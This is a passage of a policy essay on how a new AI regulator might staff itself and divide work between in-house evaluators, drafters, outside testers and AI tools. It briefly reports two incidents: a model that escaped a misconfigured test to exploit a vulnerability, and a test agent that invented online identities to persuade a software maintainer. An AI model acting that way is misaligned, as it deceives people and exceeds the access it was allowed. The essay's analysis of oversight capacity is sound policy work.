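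An agency can start taking incident reports with a secure inbox and a short form, as long as the law specifies what companies must report. Without a legal duty to report, governments depend on what companies choose to reveal. On 6 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Meta disclosed that a misconfigured test had let one of its models reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

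Government testers can cause incidents too. An AI agent in one of the British institute's tests invented online identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code. The attempt failed, and nobody has identified any harm, but an agency that runs such tests needs a way to report incidents it causes.

A new regulator can develop contracting skills last, unless it plans to buy most of its tests. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the US government's audit office (GAO), reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies and recommended that the agencies collect the lessons and use them in later purchases. A new agency could learn from an older agency's purchases and borrow one of its experienced buyers.

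### A few experts or many generalists

An agency with a small budget might hire a few very good specialists or a larger number of capable officials who learn about AI on the job. Von Knebel argues for specialists, warning that a regulator who has fallen behind the technology can't ask companies critical questions. British regulators told the Turing researchers something closer to the case for generalists. They wanted non-specialists to understand AI too, since an expert's warning is of little use if the people writing the rule can't follow it.

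The American agency plans suggest that having experts somewhere in the organisation isn't enough. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with many AI researchers, yet it wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The health department listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, directly or indirectly, and more than 30 collections of relevant information. Lawrence and colleagues think it could do this probably because it had already worked hard on an AI strategy. The energy department may have had few powers over AI, but its laboratories don't seem to have helped it explain that in any detail.

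Specialists also protect an agency from only some kinds of industry influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. A good tester can spot a misleading benchmark but can do little about a subject that ministers never ask the agency to consider.

When an agency is drafting its first rule, a few senior specialists are probably more useful than many generalists, provided the specialists work directly with the people drafting it. Generalists become more useful later, when the agency has hundreds of filings to process.

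### A central pool or experts in each regulator

According to Gilbert + Tobin, British regulators in the Turing study unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They also opposed a unit inside government, which they thought might threaten their independence. They preferred a hub, based at a neutral research institution, that would train their staff, build shared tools and help them pool experts. The Turing Institute recommended the hub and was an obvious candidate to host it, and the regulators had their own reasons not to want a rival regulator.

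There is still a good argument for putting experts in each regulator. Katherine Holden of the technology industry group techUK told a UK Parliament committee that sector regulators understand the existing rules in their fields and how firms there use AI. A medical regulator is much more likely than an AI tester to know which errors in a diagnosis are dangerous.

The argument for a shared pool of specialists is that they are scarce. Suppose a country has 20 of them and ten regulators. If each regulator gets two, none can form a team to cover cyber-attacks, discrimination and medical errors, and one resignation halves a regulator's expertise. A pool could send five people to each of four regulators, though the other six would have to wait. France has a pool like this, PEReN, which provides data scientists to regulators of digital platforms.

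The Tony Blair Institute would combine the two by giving existing regulators much more money and expertise, and perhaps some shared capacity. This seems sensible for AI, because hospitals, banks and schools may all use the same general-purpose model. A central team can test the model once, and sector experts can judge what its faults mean for patients or borrowers. The central team would also need good contacts with other authorities. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* notes that one system may raise questions of data protection, equality, consumer and competition law, each with its own authority.

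The best place for the first specialists depends on what the first rule covers. They need to be in one place if it covers developers of advanced models, while at least some of them need to be at the medical regulator if it covers AI in medicine.

### Running tests or reading them

Many regulators will at first have little choice but to rely on others to test AI systems. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), by researchers who assess AI systems for companies, reports that the EU's national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in AI assessment, depending on the country. In the arrangement it describes, companies build the systems, outside specialists assess them and the authorities supervise.

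Reviewing other people's tests also takes less staff time than running new ones. If a test takes ten person-weeks and a careful review takes one, ten specialists who each work 45 weeks a year could run 45 tests or review 450.

But a reader also has to notice what the testers didn't try, and people learn this mostly by running tests themselves.

An agency could do some of both. If the ten specialists spent a fifth of their time repeating developers' tests, they could repeat nine a year and still review 360. Developers wouldn't know which nine the agency would choose, so they would have a reason to be careful with every test. This only works if the agency has enough access to repeat a test properly.

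### AI tools in place of scarce staff

AI tools could change these numbers a lot, because AI can already run many tests and read long documents quickly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, built an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would and looks for tricks such as fees that appear only at the checkout. The authority was then able to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others, according to a forum of four British regulators (DRCF, 2026).

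The Financial Conduct Authority had AI models pose as consumers to find websites that make tasks such as cancelling a subscription needlessly hard. The models did many of these checks quickly but sometimes misread pages, and the authority concluded that people still had to review the results.

PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the same authority, which regulates roughly 35,500 firms, is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring financial markets.

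Most regulators are less advanced. In the Cambridge survey, 31% of the authorities that answered the question were piloting or using AI to detect market misconduct. Only 3 of 23 were piloting or using it to draft rules, the task that matters most when AI rules are first framed. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI currently helps regulators more with enforcing rules than writing them.

AI tools can save a lot of staff time on incident reports. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 reports a year, of which 20 are serious. An AI tool flags 95% of the serious ones and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. Staff then read 118 reports instead of 2,000, and 99 of the 118 are false alarms. If each report takes half a day, the tool cuts the work from 1,000 days to 59. It also misses one serious report, and the agency won't learn this unless someone checks a sample of the reports the tool didn't flag.

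Automated model evaluations could save even more time if they are good enough. But someone has to check that they are, and the four British regulators found that writing the questions and reference answers to test their own AI tools took a lot of time. AI tools therefore let the first few specialists do much more, but regulators still need those specialists.

An AI regulator may also depend on a company it supervises for its own tools, a problem that a competition authority mostly doesn't have. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. If an AI regulator did the same, an interruption like the one in June could take away both its tools and the models it meant to test. It could reduce the risk by testing each developer's models with another's, or by running open-weight models on its own computers.

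### An illustration with 40 posts and 12 months

A hypothetical new agency has 40 posts and must publish its first rule on advanced AI models in 12 months. Its head could fill the posts according to any of the three views about expertise.

| Posts | Early expertise decides | Law and politics decide | Expertise can be bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Turning findings into legal text | 6 | 16 | 7 |
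| Obtaining and using access | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Contracting outside work | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Handling incident reports | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Hiring | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leadership and administration | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Decisions left weakest | Scope and triggers | Thresholds and checking | Definitions and checking |

If hiring takes six months, the 18 evaluators under the early-expertise view each have 26 weeks before the deadline, or 468 person-weeks in total. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic took 27.5 person-weeks, so they could complete about 17 studies of that size. This is enough to compare several possible thresholds and find out which tests work. But with only six people drafting, the agency may give too little thought to which companies the rule should cover and what officials are allowed to do after a bad result. It may also limit its definition of danger to what its evaluators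 know how to test.

By contrast, the agency that puts law first has 16 drafters, who can write careful provisions on scope, appeals and the power to stop a release. But its four evaluators have time for fewer than four studies, so the agency will probably copy another country's compute threshold and accept developers' own test results. The damage may be small if the statute lets officials replace both later.

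An agency that buys expertise has to wait for it. If a tender takes six months and the work another three, the first report arrives in month nine, provided the agency had procurement staff from the start. By then, the contractor's choice of tests has defined which capabilities count as dangerous, and the agency has three months left to decide whether it agrees. The rule will probably assign the checking to outside evaluators too, because the agency knows how to manage them. Five in-house evaluators may be too few to set a standard for that work while also supervising the contracts.

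Faster hiring helps all three plans, but it helps the early-expertise plan most. If 18 evaluators arrive after two months, they do as much work before the deadline as 30 who arrive after six. But if the agency fills only three in ten posts, as the Pentagon office did, it gets about five of the 18, no more than the buying plan calls for.

A regulator's head who isn't sure which view is right could start from the law-first plan and move six posts from drafting to evaluation, leaving ten drafters and ten evaluators. The evaluators could finish about nine studies, and each could work with one drafter. The pairs would write more slowly than drafters alone, but in a rule about cyber-attacks they would probably specify how many attempts the model gets.
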